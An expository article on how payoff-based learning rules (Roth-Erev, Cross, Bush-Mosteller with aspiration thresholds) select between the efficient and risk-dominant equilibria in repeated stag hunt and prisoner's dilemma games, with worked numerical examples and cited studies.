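# Satisfaction thresholds and reinforcement learning in repeated games: which equilibrium each selects

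## Two equilibria, and learners who see only their own payoffs

In game theory, a game is a situation in which several players each choose an action and each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game round after round. Many games have several equilibria, or outcomes at which play could settle, and the study of which one the players reach is called equilibrium selection. Much of that work assumes that players know the payoffs and can reason about one another. Another tradition, with roots in animal psychology, assumes only that a player tries an action, receives a payoff, and becomes more or less likely to try that action again. Some of these learners respond only to the size of the payoff. Others compare it with a satisfaction threshold, or aspiration level, the payoff they count as good enough.

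The usual definition of a resting point is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only their own action. The equilibrium is strict if any such change would lower that player's payoff.

### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

The running example is a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A is hunting the stag and B is hunting the hare. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

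| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| Player plays B | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |

Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma (2011), in *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games*, use the same game with every payoff lower by 1.

Both (A,A) and (B,B) are strict Nash equilibria. A player who alone deviates from (A,A) gets 3 instead of 5, a loss of 2, and one who alone deviates from (B,B) gets 1 instead of 4, a loss of 3. (A,A) is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because each player gets more there than at (B,B). It is also Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

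Uncertainty about the partner favors (B,B). Let p be the probability that the partner plays A. The expected payoff is 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p from A and 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p from B, so A is better only if p exceeds 0.6. A player who thinks the partner equally likely to play either action expects 3 from A and 3.5 from B, and should play B. That makes (B,B) the risk-dominant equilibrium. A player who leaves an equilibrium alone loses 3 at (B,B) and 2 at (A,A), and the 0.6 threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, 3/(3 + 2). In a symmetric game of this size, the risk-dominant equilibrium is therefore the one with the larger loss.

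Unlike in the hunting story, a hare hunter in the table does a little worse when the partner hunts the stag. In the safe-B variant, a B player earns 4 whatever the partner does.

The other game that matters here is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate (C) or defect (D).

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays C | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Player plays D | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

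In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating whatever the partner does, so (D,D) is the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves both players worse off than (C,C). The efficient outcome is an equilibrium in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma, which makes the prisoner's dilemma a useful check on any learning rule that reaches (A,A) in the stag hunt. If the same rule reaches (C,C), it does so for some reason other than (C,C) being an equilibrium.

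### What the learners know

After each round a learner knows which action it took and what payoff came back. It does not observe the partner's action, and it does not have the table. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, give a formal version. A learning rule is completely uncoupled if the probabilities with which player i chooses among actions in round t depend only on that player's own earlier actions a and payoffs u:

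$$p_i(t) = F_i\big(\{a_i(\tau), u_i(\tau)\}_{\tau=1}^{t-1}\big)$$

Rules that use only a player's own payoffs have several names. *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) calls them "radically uncoupled", and *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) calls them "completely uncoupled" or "payoff-based". "Uncoupled" alone is a weaker condition, in which the player ignores the partner's payoffs but may still observe the partner's actions.

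Suppose a player in the stag hunt has chosen A ten times and received 5 each time, then chooses A again and receives 1. Anyone who knew the payoff table would infer that the partner had switched to B. The learner can't infer this, because it sees only its own payoffs and may not know that it has a partner. It knows only that A gave 5 before and has now given 1.

*Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1994) follows the economist Reinhard Selten in calling this stimulus learning, as opposed to belief learning. A belief learner uses the partner's past moves to forecast the next one and picks the best reply, so it must know its own payoffs for every combination of actions. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) notes that in the economist Peyton Young's model, belief learners who occasionally err tend towards the risk-dominant equilibrium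 in games like the stag hunt.

Players who know so little are worth studying partly because some real decision-makers are in that position. Shah and Marden's example is a wind farm, where each turbine slows the wind for the turbines behind it and engineers have no accurate model of how one turbine's setting affects the total output. Reinforcement models can also describe how some animals and people behave. According to Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, the evidence favours these models most for animals with limited reasoning and for people who learn only their own payoff in an experiment. The case is weaker for people who can see the whole payoff table.

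Repetition also matters because the partner is learning too. If one player at (A,A) tries B, the partner's payoff drops from 5 to 1, which may change the partner's next choices and, in turn, what the first player receives. Bendor and colleagues contrast this with models in which players meet a new partner from a large population each time. In those models, one player's experiment has almost no effect on anyone else's average payoff, so nobody responds to it.

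### Simon's satisfactory payoff

The idea of a threshold has a well-known source in economics, Herbert A. Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Simon objected to the standard picture of a rational chooser, who can assign a payoff to every outcome, rank all the payoffs consistently, and either foresee the result of each action or at least know the odds. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do any of this when a choice is at all complex.

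Simon's main simplification was to let payoffs take only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. The boundary is the aspiration level, a term Simon took from psychology. When options come up one after another, the chooser takes the first satisfactory one and stops looking.

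A seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even if both are satisfactory. Simon answered that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse $16,000 before knowing whether anyone will offer $25,000. He added that two values can be a fair approximation to a finer scale when extra money brings less and less extra satisfaction. Looking for a good option instead of the best one can also save a lot of effort. For two chess positions, Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves allowed about 10^24 legal variations, and that a player looking only for a good move had fewer than 100 to examine.

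Simon also let the aspiration level rise when a person finds satisfactory options easily and fall when they are hard to find. A seller whose price nobody will meet eventually lowers it until some offer is satisfactory. Simon called this a "vague principle". The appendix to the article gives a more exact one, in which a seller computes the best acceptance price for each day, but this requires nearly complete knowledge of the odds of every future offer. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts. Later writers call such behaviour satisficing, a word the article does not use. It usually means keeping an action that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

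In Simon's example, though, the offers arrive with given odds each day, regardless of what the seller has refused before. A partner in a repeated game may also have an aspiration level, and may react to what the first player does. If two satisficers in the stag hunt each count 4.5 as satisfactory, only (A,A) satisfies them both. If each would settle for 3.5, both (A,A) and (B,B) satisfy them, and Simon's account gives no reason to expect one over the other.

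### What it means to select an equilibrium

Theorists may mean several things when they say that a learning rule selects an equilibrium, and which meaning they use can reverse a conclusion.

The simplest meaning of selecting an equilibrium is locking in, where play stays at the equilibrium from some round on. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated pairs of learners with a fixed threshold of 0.5 in a prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs from the one above. Each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and when only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator 0. Both players began by cooperating with probability 0.9. About 70% of the pairs locked in to mutual cooperation and about 30% to mutual defection. Where play locks in can therefore depend on luck and on where the players start.

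Now let the players make rare mistakes. A tremble is a rare random change in a player's action or aspiration level. With trembles there is no outcome that play can never leave, so the natural thing to ask is how much time the players spend at each one over a very long stretch. An outcome is stochastically stable if its share of that time stays above zero as the trembles become vanishingly rare. In Shah and Marden's notation, a state z is stochastically stable if

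$$\lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \mu^{\varepsilon}(z) > 0$$

where ε governs how often trembles occur and μ^ε(z) is the long-run share of time in z.

When Izquierdo and colleagues added trembles to the same prisoner's dilemma, their simulations suggested that mutual defection was the only stochastically stable outcome, even though 70% of pairs had locked in to cooperation without trembles. Near mutual cooperation, a single mistaken defection gives the defector a satisfactory payoff of 4 and the partner an unsatisfactory 0, so both become more inclined to defect. Near mutual defection, a single mistaken cooperation also makes both more inclined to defect, which returns them to mutual defection. To get away from it, both have to cooperate in the same round.

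Suppose each player trembles once in 100 rounds, one tremble is enough to end cooperation, and ending defection takes two trembles at once. Cooperation then lasts about 50 rounds at a stretch and defection about 10,000, so in the long run the players cooperate roughly 0.5% of the time, wherever they start. If each trembles once in 1,000 rounds, the stretches grow to about 500 and 1,000,000 rounds, and cooperation's share falls to about 0.05%. As trembles get rarer, cooperation lasts longer, but its share of the time goes to zero.

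The answer depends on what trembles. In the simulations by Izquierdo and colleagues, a player sometimes takes the wrong action by mistake. In Bendor and colleagues' model, a player's whole inclination starts afresh, which could represent forgetting, experimenting, or a newcomer taking the player's place. In the model of Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), the aspiration level itself trembles. *Coalitional stochastic stability* cites a theorem by the economists James Bergin and Barton Lipman that, with suitably chosen error rates, any stable state of the error-free process can be selected. A claim of stochastic stability therefore needs an argument for the particular trembles it assumes.

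Selecting an equilibrium can also mean, more loosely, that the players play it most of the time. Karandikar and colleagues prove that two satisficing players end up cooperating most of the time if their aspirations adjust slowly enough and tremble rarely enough. Chasparis and colleagues show that the frequency of the efficient outcome in a class of coordination games can be made arbitrarily close to 1. Being played most of the time is a stronger property than stochastic stability alone, since two outcomes could both be stochastically stable while one of them occurs in 95% of the rounds.

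These long-run results don't specify how many rounds the learners need. Izquierdo and colleagues also tried their prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of 2, so that mutual cooperation was the only outcome that satisfied both players. Without trembles, the pair eventually locks in to it with probability 1. When one payoff could move a player's probabilities a long way (a step size of 0.5), nearly every pair was almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. With a step size of 1/16, the pairs still had about a 37% chance of cooperating after 2,097,152 rounds. Both kinds of learners end up cooperating in the limit, but only the fast ones would get there in any experiment.

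### Three questions about a learning rule

Nearly all the rules in this field derive from the law of effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed around the turn of the twentieth century. It holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat one followed by discomfort. The rules differ in how they quantify this law, and three questions distinguish them.

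Payoff reinforcement strengthens the chosen action in proportion to its payoff, so the zero point of reinforcement is a payoff of 0. The standard example is the rule of the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev. In the stag hunt, a player who tries A while the partner plays B receives 1 and becomes slightly more inclined to play A. Simon's 1953 draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* puts the zero point at the aspiration level instead, so with a threshold of 3.5, a payoff of 1 is a disappointment. The zero point also matters when comparing the running example with Chasparis and colleagues' version, in which every payoff is 1 lower. Adding 1 to every payoff leaves both equilibria and the 60% figure unchanged, because they depend only on differences between payoffs. Under payoff reinforcement, however, it means that a mismatch strengthens A for the player who chose it, whereas in Chasparis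 and colleagues' version the mismatch has no effect.

Models differ in whether the satisfaction threshold changes during play. In the classic rule of the psychologists Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller, as Izquierdo and colleagues use it, the threshold is fixed. Bendor and colleagues also hold it fixed during play, but require it to match the average payoff that the players end up earning. In other models it adjusts with experience from round to round. For example, if the threshold is 4, the payoff is 5 and the threshold closes a tenth of the gap, the new threshold is 4.1.

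Learning rules differ in how they respond to a disappointing payoff. In Bush and Mosteller's rule, it weakens the action. Karandikar and colleagues' players keep an action unless its payoff falls short of their aspiration level, in which case they switch with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (Chasparis, 2025) uses a rule in which a disappointing payoff can still strengthen the action, but by less than it otherwise would. For example, suppose a player chooses A with probability 0.5, receives 1, and has a step size of 0.1. Plain payoff reinforcement raises the probability to 0.55. With a threshold of 3.5 and a penalty of 0.2 for each unit of shortfall, Chasparis's rule raises it to 0.525.

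| Rule | Zero point | Does the threshold move? | Effect of a low payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth-Erev | 0 | There is none | Strengthens the action a little |
| Chasparis | 0 | Yes, slowly | Strengthens the action less than its size alone would |
| Bush-Mosteller | The threshold | No | Weakens the action |
| Karandikar and colleagues | The threshold | Yes | May prompt a switch |

In this literature, learning rules with different zero points can share a name, and rules that both have a threshold can have different names. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1998), in *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games*, write that game theorists use "reinforcement learning" to mean satisficing with an aspiration level. Foster and Young use the term for Roth and Erev's rule and for Bush and Mosteller's, but classify Karandikar and colleagues' model as aspiration learning.

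The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reinforcement Learning* traces the term both to psychological models of conditioning and to algorithms that applied mathematicians built for artificial agents. Those algorithms grew out of the Markov decision process, a model of a single agent whose environment responds to its actions according to fixed probabilities. But in a repeated game, as Chasparis and colleagues point out, part of a player's environment consists of other players who are also adapting, so an action that earned high payoffs in the past may not keep doing so.

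## Reinforcement by the size of the payoff: Roth-Erev and its relatives

In payoff reinforcement, a player remembers only one number for each action, called its propensity. After each round, the player adds the payoff to the propensity of the action it took. The player chooses actions with higher propensities more often. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, set out the version that most later work builds on.

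### Adding up payoffs

If a player takes action k in round t and receives a payoff of x, the propensity q of that action becomes

$$q_k(t+1) = q_k(t) + x$$

and the other propensities stay as they were. The probability of an action is its share of the total:

$$p_k(t) = \frac{q_k(t)}{\sum_j q_j(t)}$$

Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, point out that statisticians arrived at the same rule for clinical trials, using balls in an urn. Each ball stands for a treatment. The doctor draws one at random, gives the patient that treatment and puts the ball back. If the treatment works, the doctor adds another ball of the same kind.

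Suppose both propensities in the stag hunt start at 5, so a player chooses A half the time. The first round has four possible outcomes.

| Player | Partner | Payoff | New propensities (A, B) | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 5 | 10, 5 | 0.667 |
| A | B | 1 | 6, 5 | 0.545 |
| B | A | 3 | 5, 8 | 0.385 |
| B | B | 4 | 5, 9 | 0.357 |

Because every payoff is positive, any action the player takes becomes more likely, even hunting the stag alone. One action becomes more likely relative to another only if it earns more or is played more often.

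The total grows every round, so a payoff of a given size changes the choice probabilities less and less. After 1,000 rounds at an average payoff of 3.25, a payoff of 5 from A raises a 0.5 probability of choosing A by less than 0.001. Roth and Erev wanted this property because psychologists had long found that learning curves start steep and then flatten.

The curve's initial steepness depends on the sum of the initial propensities, which Roth and Erev call their strength. When the initial propensities are weak, chance outcomes in the early rounds affect play much more. With 5 on each action, a single round in which both players choose A, which happens a quarter of the time, raises each player's probability of choosing A from 50% to 67%. With 50 on each action, the same round raises it only to 52%, and the players would need six such rounds in a row to get past 60%.

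Roth and Erev also tried three modifications, one of which is a cutoff that sets any probability below 1% to zero. The cutoff speeds up learning, but they acknowledge that a run of luck can then eliminate the better action for good.

With experimentation, part of each payoff reinforces similar actions. *On Learning To Become a Successful Loser* (Bereby-Meyer and Erev, 1998) gives a simple form for two actions, with experimentation parameter ε. When the chosen action pays x, it gets a reinforcement of (1 − ε)x and the other action gets εx, so in the long run neither action's probability can fall below ε.

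This changes which outcomes can last. Take ε = 0.2, the value that best fitted Erev and Roth's data, and suppose both players choose A 80% of the time. A then pays more on average, 4.2 against 3.2 for B. But of the 4 units a player earns in an average round, A's propensity receives only 2.8, or 70%. Because that is less than 80%, A's share of play falls on average until both players choose A about 38% of the time. With ε = 0.05, play can stay at around 84% A, but two players who start with the same probability of choosing A have to start above 65% to get there. Even modest experimentation therefore works against the efficient equilibrium in this game.

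Forgetting multiplies every propensity by 1 − φ after each round, where φ is a small number. If φ is 0.001 and payoffs average 4, the total propensity climbs toward 4,000, where the 0.1% lost each round equals the 4 units gained. From then on, a payoff of a given size has about the same effect in every round, so learning stops slowing down. *Predicting How People Play Games* (Erev and Roth, 1998) reports that forgetting improved the model's predictions of laboratory play.

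### Constant steps

A related rule, which goes back to the economist John Cross, has no propensities and changes the probabilities directly. Engineers use much the same update in learning automata, simple devices that choose actions at random and adjust the odds from feedback. If p is the probability of A, u the payoff and s the step size, then

$$p \;\to\; \begin{cases} p + s\,u\,(1-p) & \text{after playing A}\\ p - s\,u\,p & \text{after playing B}\end{cases}$$

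The step size s has to be small enough that s times u never exceeds 1. Roth and Erev's basic rule is the same update with a step size of 1/(Q + u), where Q is the player's total propensity before the round. The two rules differ only in that Roth and Erev's step shrinks as payoffs accumulate, while Cross's stays constant.

Starting from 50:50 with a step size of 0.01, a player in the stag hunt can see these changes.

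| Player | Partner | Payoff | Change in the probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 5 | +0.025 |
| A | B | 1 | +0.005 |
| B | A | 3 | −0.015 |
| B | B | 4 | −0.020 |

All four are equally likely, so the average change is −0.00125. This is much smaller than any of the individual changes, but it is always in the same direction. Play drifts towards B, which earns 3.5 on average, while A earns 3.

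The general formula takes one line of algebra. Let u_A and u_B be the average payoffs of the two actions. The player chooses A a fraction p of the time, which raises the probability by s·u_A·(1 − p), and chooses B the rest of the time, which lowers it by s·u_B·p. The expected change is

$$s\,p\,(1-p)\,(u_A - u_B)$$

A player reinforces a frequent action more often, but each reinforcement raises that action's probability by less. These two effects cancel, so whether an action tends to become more frequent depends on how its average payoff compares with the others', even though the player never compares average payoffs.

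As the players drift towards B, each gives the other less reason to play A, so the drift speeds up. Above the 60% tipping point, A yields more, and both players move towards (A,A) instead. In the safe-B variant, where B always yields 4, the tipping point rises to 75%.

### The replicator dynamics

With a very small step size and a great many rounds, the random jumps average out and play follows a pair of differential equations. Let x be the first player's probability of A and y the second player's. In the stag hunt,

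$$\dot x = x(1-x)(5y-3), \qquad \dot y = y(1-y)(5x-3)$$

These are the replicator dynamics, which biologists use to describe how a type spreads through a population when its payoff is above average. Here the probability that a learner chooses an action takes the place of a type's share of the population. Chasparis groups Cross's rule, Roth and Erev's rule and several others as discrete-time versions of these dynamics.

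The 60% tipping point applies when both players start with the same probability of A. If they start with different probabilities, the tipping point becomes a curve, because each player responds to the other's probability. The ratio of x³(1 − x)² to y³(1 − y)² stays constant along any path of the two equations, and it equals 1 on the curve that separates the starting points leading to each equilibrium. If one player starts at 50% A, the other has to start above about 70% for play to reach (A,A).

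The tipping point depends little on payoff reinforcement itself. *Basins of Attraction* (Golman and Page, 2009) shows that in symmetric games with two actions, the starting points that lead to each equilibrium are the same under the replicator dynamics and under belief learning. A player who reasons from a 50:50 guess about the partner and a player who only adds up payoffs from a 50:50 start both move toward the risk-dominant equilibrium.

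In Roth and Erev's rule, each player's step size depends on what that player has earned so far. Hopkins and Posch show that the rule's average motion follows a variant of the replicator dynamics named after the biologist John Maynard Smith, in which the speed is divided by the player's own average payoff. A player who has been doing well therefore adjusts more slowly than a partner who has been doing badly. Beggs (2005), in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning*, establishes the same link by a different method.

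Rules that share the replicator dynamics as a limit can still behave differently at the step sizes people would use. *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos) compares three other such rules, including one based on imitation, and finds drastic differences even in symmetric games with two actions.

### Where Roth-Erev play ends up

Hopkins and Posch prove that Roth and Erev's basic rule has zero probability of converging to an outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium. They also rule out convergence to any equilibrium that is unstable under the Maynard Smith dynamics, meaning that play slightly off it tends to move further away. The theorem requires all payoffs and all initial propensities to be positive.

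In the stag hunt, this excludes the two mismatches. It also excludes the third Nash equilibrium, where both players choose A with probability 0.6, because a small change in either direction leads them to (A,A) or (B,B).

That leaves open whether play settles at all. Hopkins and Posch answer this in a second result, for games that simple rescaling turns into ones where both players always get the same payoff. The stag hunt is one such game. Adding 2 to whatever a player earns against B doesn't change whether A or B is better for that player, and it gives both players 5 at (A,A), 6 at (B,B) and 3 at a mismatch. The average of this shared payoff never falls along the expected path of learning, so the path cannot cycle, and play converges to (A,A) or (B,B) with probability 1.

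Play can end at either (A,A) or (B,B). Ianni's *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Throught Reinforcement* shows, for a rule of this kind, that once players have been learning long enough, play close to a strict Nash equilibrium settles on it. Both (A,A) and (B,B) are strict, and the theorems do not single out the one that pays more. With strong initial propensities and a 50:50 start, luck mostly averages out and the pair almost always ends at (B,B). With weak initial propensities, an early round or two of mutual A can carry the pair past the tipping point.

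The prisoner's dilemma confirms that payoff reinforcement does not especially favour efficient outcomes. Beggs proves that Roth and Erev's rule, when all players use it, eliminates dominated actions, which do worse than some alternative whatever the partner does. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is dominated, so these learners end at (D,D).

Convergence can be very slow. Near (B,B), a player earns 4 from B and about 1 from A, and the probability of playing A falls in proportion to n^(−3/4), where n is the number of rounds. Cutting that probability to a tenth takes about 22 times as many rounds. Near (A,A), a player earns 5 from A but still earns 3 from B, so the probability of playing B falls only as n^(−2/5), and cutting it to a tenth takes about 316 times as many rounds. Under Cross's rule, which has a constant step size, the probability of the other action falls exponentially in both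 cases.

For this reason Roth and Erev thought a model's medium-term predictions mattered more than its limit. One of their examples is a simplified ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands between 1 and 9 units out of 10. The responder accepts or rejects, and rejection leaves both with nothing. A demand of any size can be part of a Nash equilibrium, but if the responder would accept any positive amount, the proposer should demand 9. In simulations from random starting propensities, players with the cutoff usually ended far from that outcome, sometimes not at any equilibrium. With forgetting and experimentation they began to approach it, but only after staying elsewhere for a very long time.

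### Locking in to the wrong outcome

The exclusion of mismatches is intuitive but was surprisingly hard to prove. Laslier, Topol and Walliser argued for it in 2001 in games with two players and two actions. According to Hopkins and Posch, the 2001 proof relied on a theorem by Robin Pemantle, which guarantees that a random process leaves an unstable point if chance pushes it in every direction there. The theorem does not apply at a mismatch, because one player always plays A and the other always plays B, so their play is not random. Hopkins and Posch concluded that the claim was correct even though the proof was flawed.

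In their own argument, one player keeps choosing A against a partner who keeps choosing B. The A player's total propensity grows by at most 5 a round, so after n rounds the probability of trying B is still at least q/(Q + 5n), where q is the initial propensity of B and Q is the initial total. These probabilities sum to infinity over all rounds, so the player tries B infinitely often. Each try yields about 4, while A yields about 1, so B's propensity grows proportionally faster than the total, and its share cannot shrink to zero.

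The first part of this argument fails when the step size is constant. Under Cross's rule with a step size of 0.1, each mismatch cuts the A player's probability of B by 10% and the B player's probability of A by 30%. These probabilities shrink so fast that their sum over all rounds is finite, so there is a positive chance that neither player ever tries the other action again. Starting from 50:50, about one pair in 1,300 plays the same mismatch in every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, about 1.8% of pairs cooperate in every round. They happen to cooperate at first, and they learn to repeat it too quickly to find out that defecting pays more.

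Large steps also weaken the drift towards the risk-dominant equilibrium. With a step size of 0.1 and a 50:50 start, about 8.3% of pairs play (A,A) forever from the first round and only 4.7% play (B,B), because a payoff of 5 reduces the probability of the other action faster than a payoff of 4 does. The drift calculation is therefore reliable only when steps are small. Small steps also make permanent mismatches rarer. At a step size of 0.01, the chance of one starting in the first round is below one in 10^30, though not zero. Hopkins and Posch cite Börgers and Sarin's 1997 proof that a process with constant steps can converge to an outcome that is not an equilibrium.

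A shrinking step is not enough on its own, because how it shrinks also matters. Brian Arthur proposed a version of Roth and Erev's rule that rescales the propensities every round, so that after n rounds they add up to n times a constant C. The step size is then about 1/(nC). Hopkins and Posch describe a game in which one action always pays 2 and the other always pays 1. If C is below 1, two of Arthur's learners can still settle permanently on an outcome in which at least one of them plays the worse action. While a player repeats an action that pays u, the probability of the other action falls roughly as n^(−u/C). When u is larger than C, these probabilities have a finite sum, as they do under constant steps, so the player may never try the other action again. In games where each player has two actions, setting C above every payoff rules this out.

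Forgetting brings the problem back for Roth and Erev's own rule because it stops the step size from shrinking. Experimentation removes the problem again by keeping both actions in use. Trembles also remove it when the step size is constant, as in Chasparis's *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025).

### Adding a constant to every payoff

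Adding 100 to every payoff in the stag hunt doesn't change the equilibria or the tipping point, but it slows learning under Roth and Erev's basic rule. The total propensity grows by about 103 a round instead of about 3, while the difference between the two actions' payoffs stays the same. At 50:50, the drift after a given number of rounds is about 32 times weaker. Near (B,B), cutting the probability of playing A to a tenth takes 22 times as many rounds with the original payoffs, and more than 10^34 times as many with the higher ones.

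The constant also makes the first few rounds more important. If the initial propensities are still 5 and 5, a player who chooses A in the first round and meets a partner who chooses B receives 101. That player then has a 95% chance of choosing A again in the second round, even though hunting the stag alone is still the worst result in the game.

Under Cross's rule, the expected drift for a given step size stays the same because it depends only on the difference between the payoffs. But a payoff of 105 requires a step size below 0.0096, compared with up to 0.2 in the original game, so the constant slows this rule too.

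Negative payoffs are worse still for the basic rule, since they could push a propensity below zero, where it no longer gives a probability. Bereby-Meyer and Erev describe a repair that Erev and Roth introduced in 1996. The player reinforces an action by its payoff minus the lowest payoff possible in the game:

$$R(x) = x - x_{\min}$$

In the stag hunt, subtracting the lowest payoff reduces every payoff by 1, which gives exactly Chasparis and colleagues' version of the game. Adding 100 to every payoff makes no difference after this subtraction, because the lowest payoff also rises by 100.

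The lowest payoff serves here as a hidden reference point, which a player needs to know. Bereby-Meyer and Erev suggest that players could learn it in the first few rounds. That works if early play is varied, but a pair that plays (B,B) from the start sees only 4s. If each player takes 4 to be the minimum, (B,B) earns no reinforcement. The repair also takes the game slightly outside Hopkins and Posch's theorem, which requires every payoff to be positive.

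Another way to cancel the constant is to choose actions by their average payoffs instead of their accumulated ones. Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999), in *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, describe a rule that makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(λv), where v is the average payoff from that action so far and λ sets how sharply the player responds to differences. Adding 100 to every payoff multiplies e^(λv) by e^(100λ) for both actions, so the factor cancels in the probabilities. The starting values of v have to rise by 100 as well, or the first action the player tries will look far better than the other.

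Erev and Roth also tried a reference point that adjusts with experience. It starts at 0 and moves 1% of the way towards each payoff above it and 2% of the way towards each payoff below it. Erev and colleagues simulated a player with this reference point who repeatedly guesses which of two events will happen, when one of them happens 70% of the time. With payoffs of 4 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, the player gradually learns to favor the likelier event. With payoffs of 104 and 100, the player is still choosing almost at random after 500 rounds. Learning is slow even if the same event happens every time.

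The reference point takes hundreds of rounds to climb to 100. Until then, right and wrong guesses both earn large reinforcements, and the propensities build up to several thousand. After that, a right guess adds only a few units, too few to change the relative propensities much. Erev and colleagues thought this prediction was unlikely and considered it a fault in the model.

A reference point that can rise above the lowest payoff can also make some reinforcements negative. For example, a payoff of 3 against a reference point of 3.5 subtracts 0.5 from the propensities. Erev and Roth set a minimum propensity of 0.0001 so that a run of such payoffs can't push a propensity below zero.

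## Reinforcement against a fixed threshold: Bush-Mosteller

When the reference point is above the lowest payoff, some payoffs count as setbacks. Psychologists were modelling setbacks in the 1950s, and the best-known rule from that time is Bush and Mosteller's. Its modern form has a fixed aspiration level. In the stag hunt, that level determines which outcomes can last.

### One payoff, one update

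Macy and Flache (2002), in *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, put the rule in the form that later work uses. A player with aspiration level T who receives a payoff u first computes a stimulus σ:

$$\sigma = \frac{u - T}{\max_{u'} |u' - T|}$$

The denominator is the largest distance between T and any payoff the player could receive in the game, so σ lies between −1 and 1. The player then changes p, the probability of the action it has just taken, with a step size s between 0 and 1:

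$$p \;\to\; \begin{cases} p + s\,\sigma\,(1-p) & \text{if } \sigma \ge 0\\ p + s\,\sigma\,p & \text{if } \sigma < 0\end{cases}$$

A satisfactory payoff raises p by a fraction of 1 − p, and a disappointing one lowers p by a fraction of p. If T is below every payoff, no payoff is disappointing, and the rule reduces to Cross's.

Suppose a stag hunter has a threshold of 3.5, a step size of 0.5 and an even chance of playing either action. The payoff farthest from 3.5 is 1, so the denominator is 3.5 − 1 = 2.5.

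| Player | Partner | Payoff | Stimulus | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 5 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| A | B | 1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| B | A | 3 | −0.2 | 0.55 |
| B | B | 4 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

Under Roth and Erev's rule, hunting the stag alone made A slightly more likely. Here it cuts the probability of A in half.

Bush and Mosteller's original model sorted the result of each trial into a few kinds of event, typically reward and non-reward, and gave each event a fixed effect on the probability of a response. It had neither payoffs of different sizes nor an aspiration level. If a reward closes a fifth of the gap between the probability and 1, an animal that turns left with probability 0.5 and finds food there will turn left with probability 0.6 on the next trial, however much food it found. To apply the model to a game, an economist has to decide which payoffs count as rewards, and does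 so by setting an aspiration level.

Sometimes the choice of threshold is obvious. Bendor and colleagues point out that the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter modeled firms as expanding profitable activities and shrinking losing ones, which amounts to a Bush-Mosteller rule with a threshold of zero profit. A stag hunt has no similarly natural line between good and bad payoffs.

To scale the stimulus, a player must also know the largest possible distance between a payoff and the threshold, just as Erev and Roth's player needed to know the lowest payoff. Adding a constant to every payoff changes nothing if the threshold rises by the same amount. But if the threshold stays at 4.5 while every payoff in the stag hunt rises by 1, (B,B) pays 5 instead of 4 and now satisfies both players instead of disappointing them.

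### What can lock in at each height

Macy and Flache call an outcome a self-reinforcing equilibrium if both players find it satisfactory and keep repeating it. Izquierdo and colleagues define it more precisely as a state in which each player chooses one action with certainty and receives a payoff above their own threshold. Neither player ever leaves that state. To list a game's self-reinforcing equilibria, one only has to check which outcomes give both players payoffs above their thresholds.

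| Threshold | Outcomes that satisfy both players | Where play ends |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | All four | Any of the four, including a mismatch |
| Between 1 and 4 | (A,A) and (B,B) | Either one |
| Between 4 and 5 | (A,A) | (A,A) |
| Above 5 | None | Play never settles |

The last column rests on theorems in Izquierdo's *Advancing Learning and Evolutionary Game Theory with an Application to Social Dilemmas* (2008). They cover every game with two players and two actions in which no payoff exactly equals a threshold. If at least one outcome satisfies both players, play converges to such an outcome with probability 1. If both players also begin with some chance of each action, every such outcome has a positive chance of being the final one. If no outcome satisfies both players, play keeps fluctuating, and the share of time it spends in each state doesn't depend on where it began.

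A fixed threshold selects the efficient equilibrium only when the threshold is between 4 and 5, because the other equilibrium then fails to satisfy the players. Between 1 and 4, the players' starting point and luck determine which equilibrium they reach. A threshold above 5 is worse than one that is too low. With a threshold of 6 and small learning steps, each player ends up choosing A about 47% of the time and earns about 3.2 a round, less than at either equilibrium.

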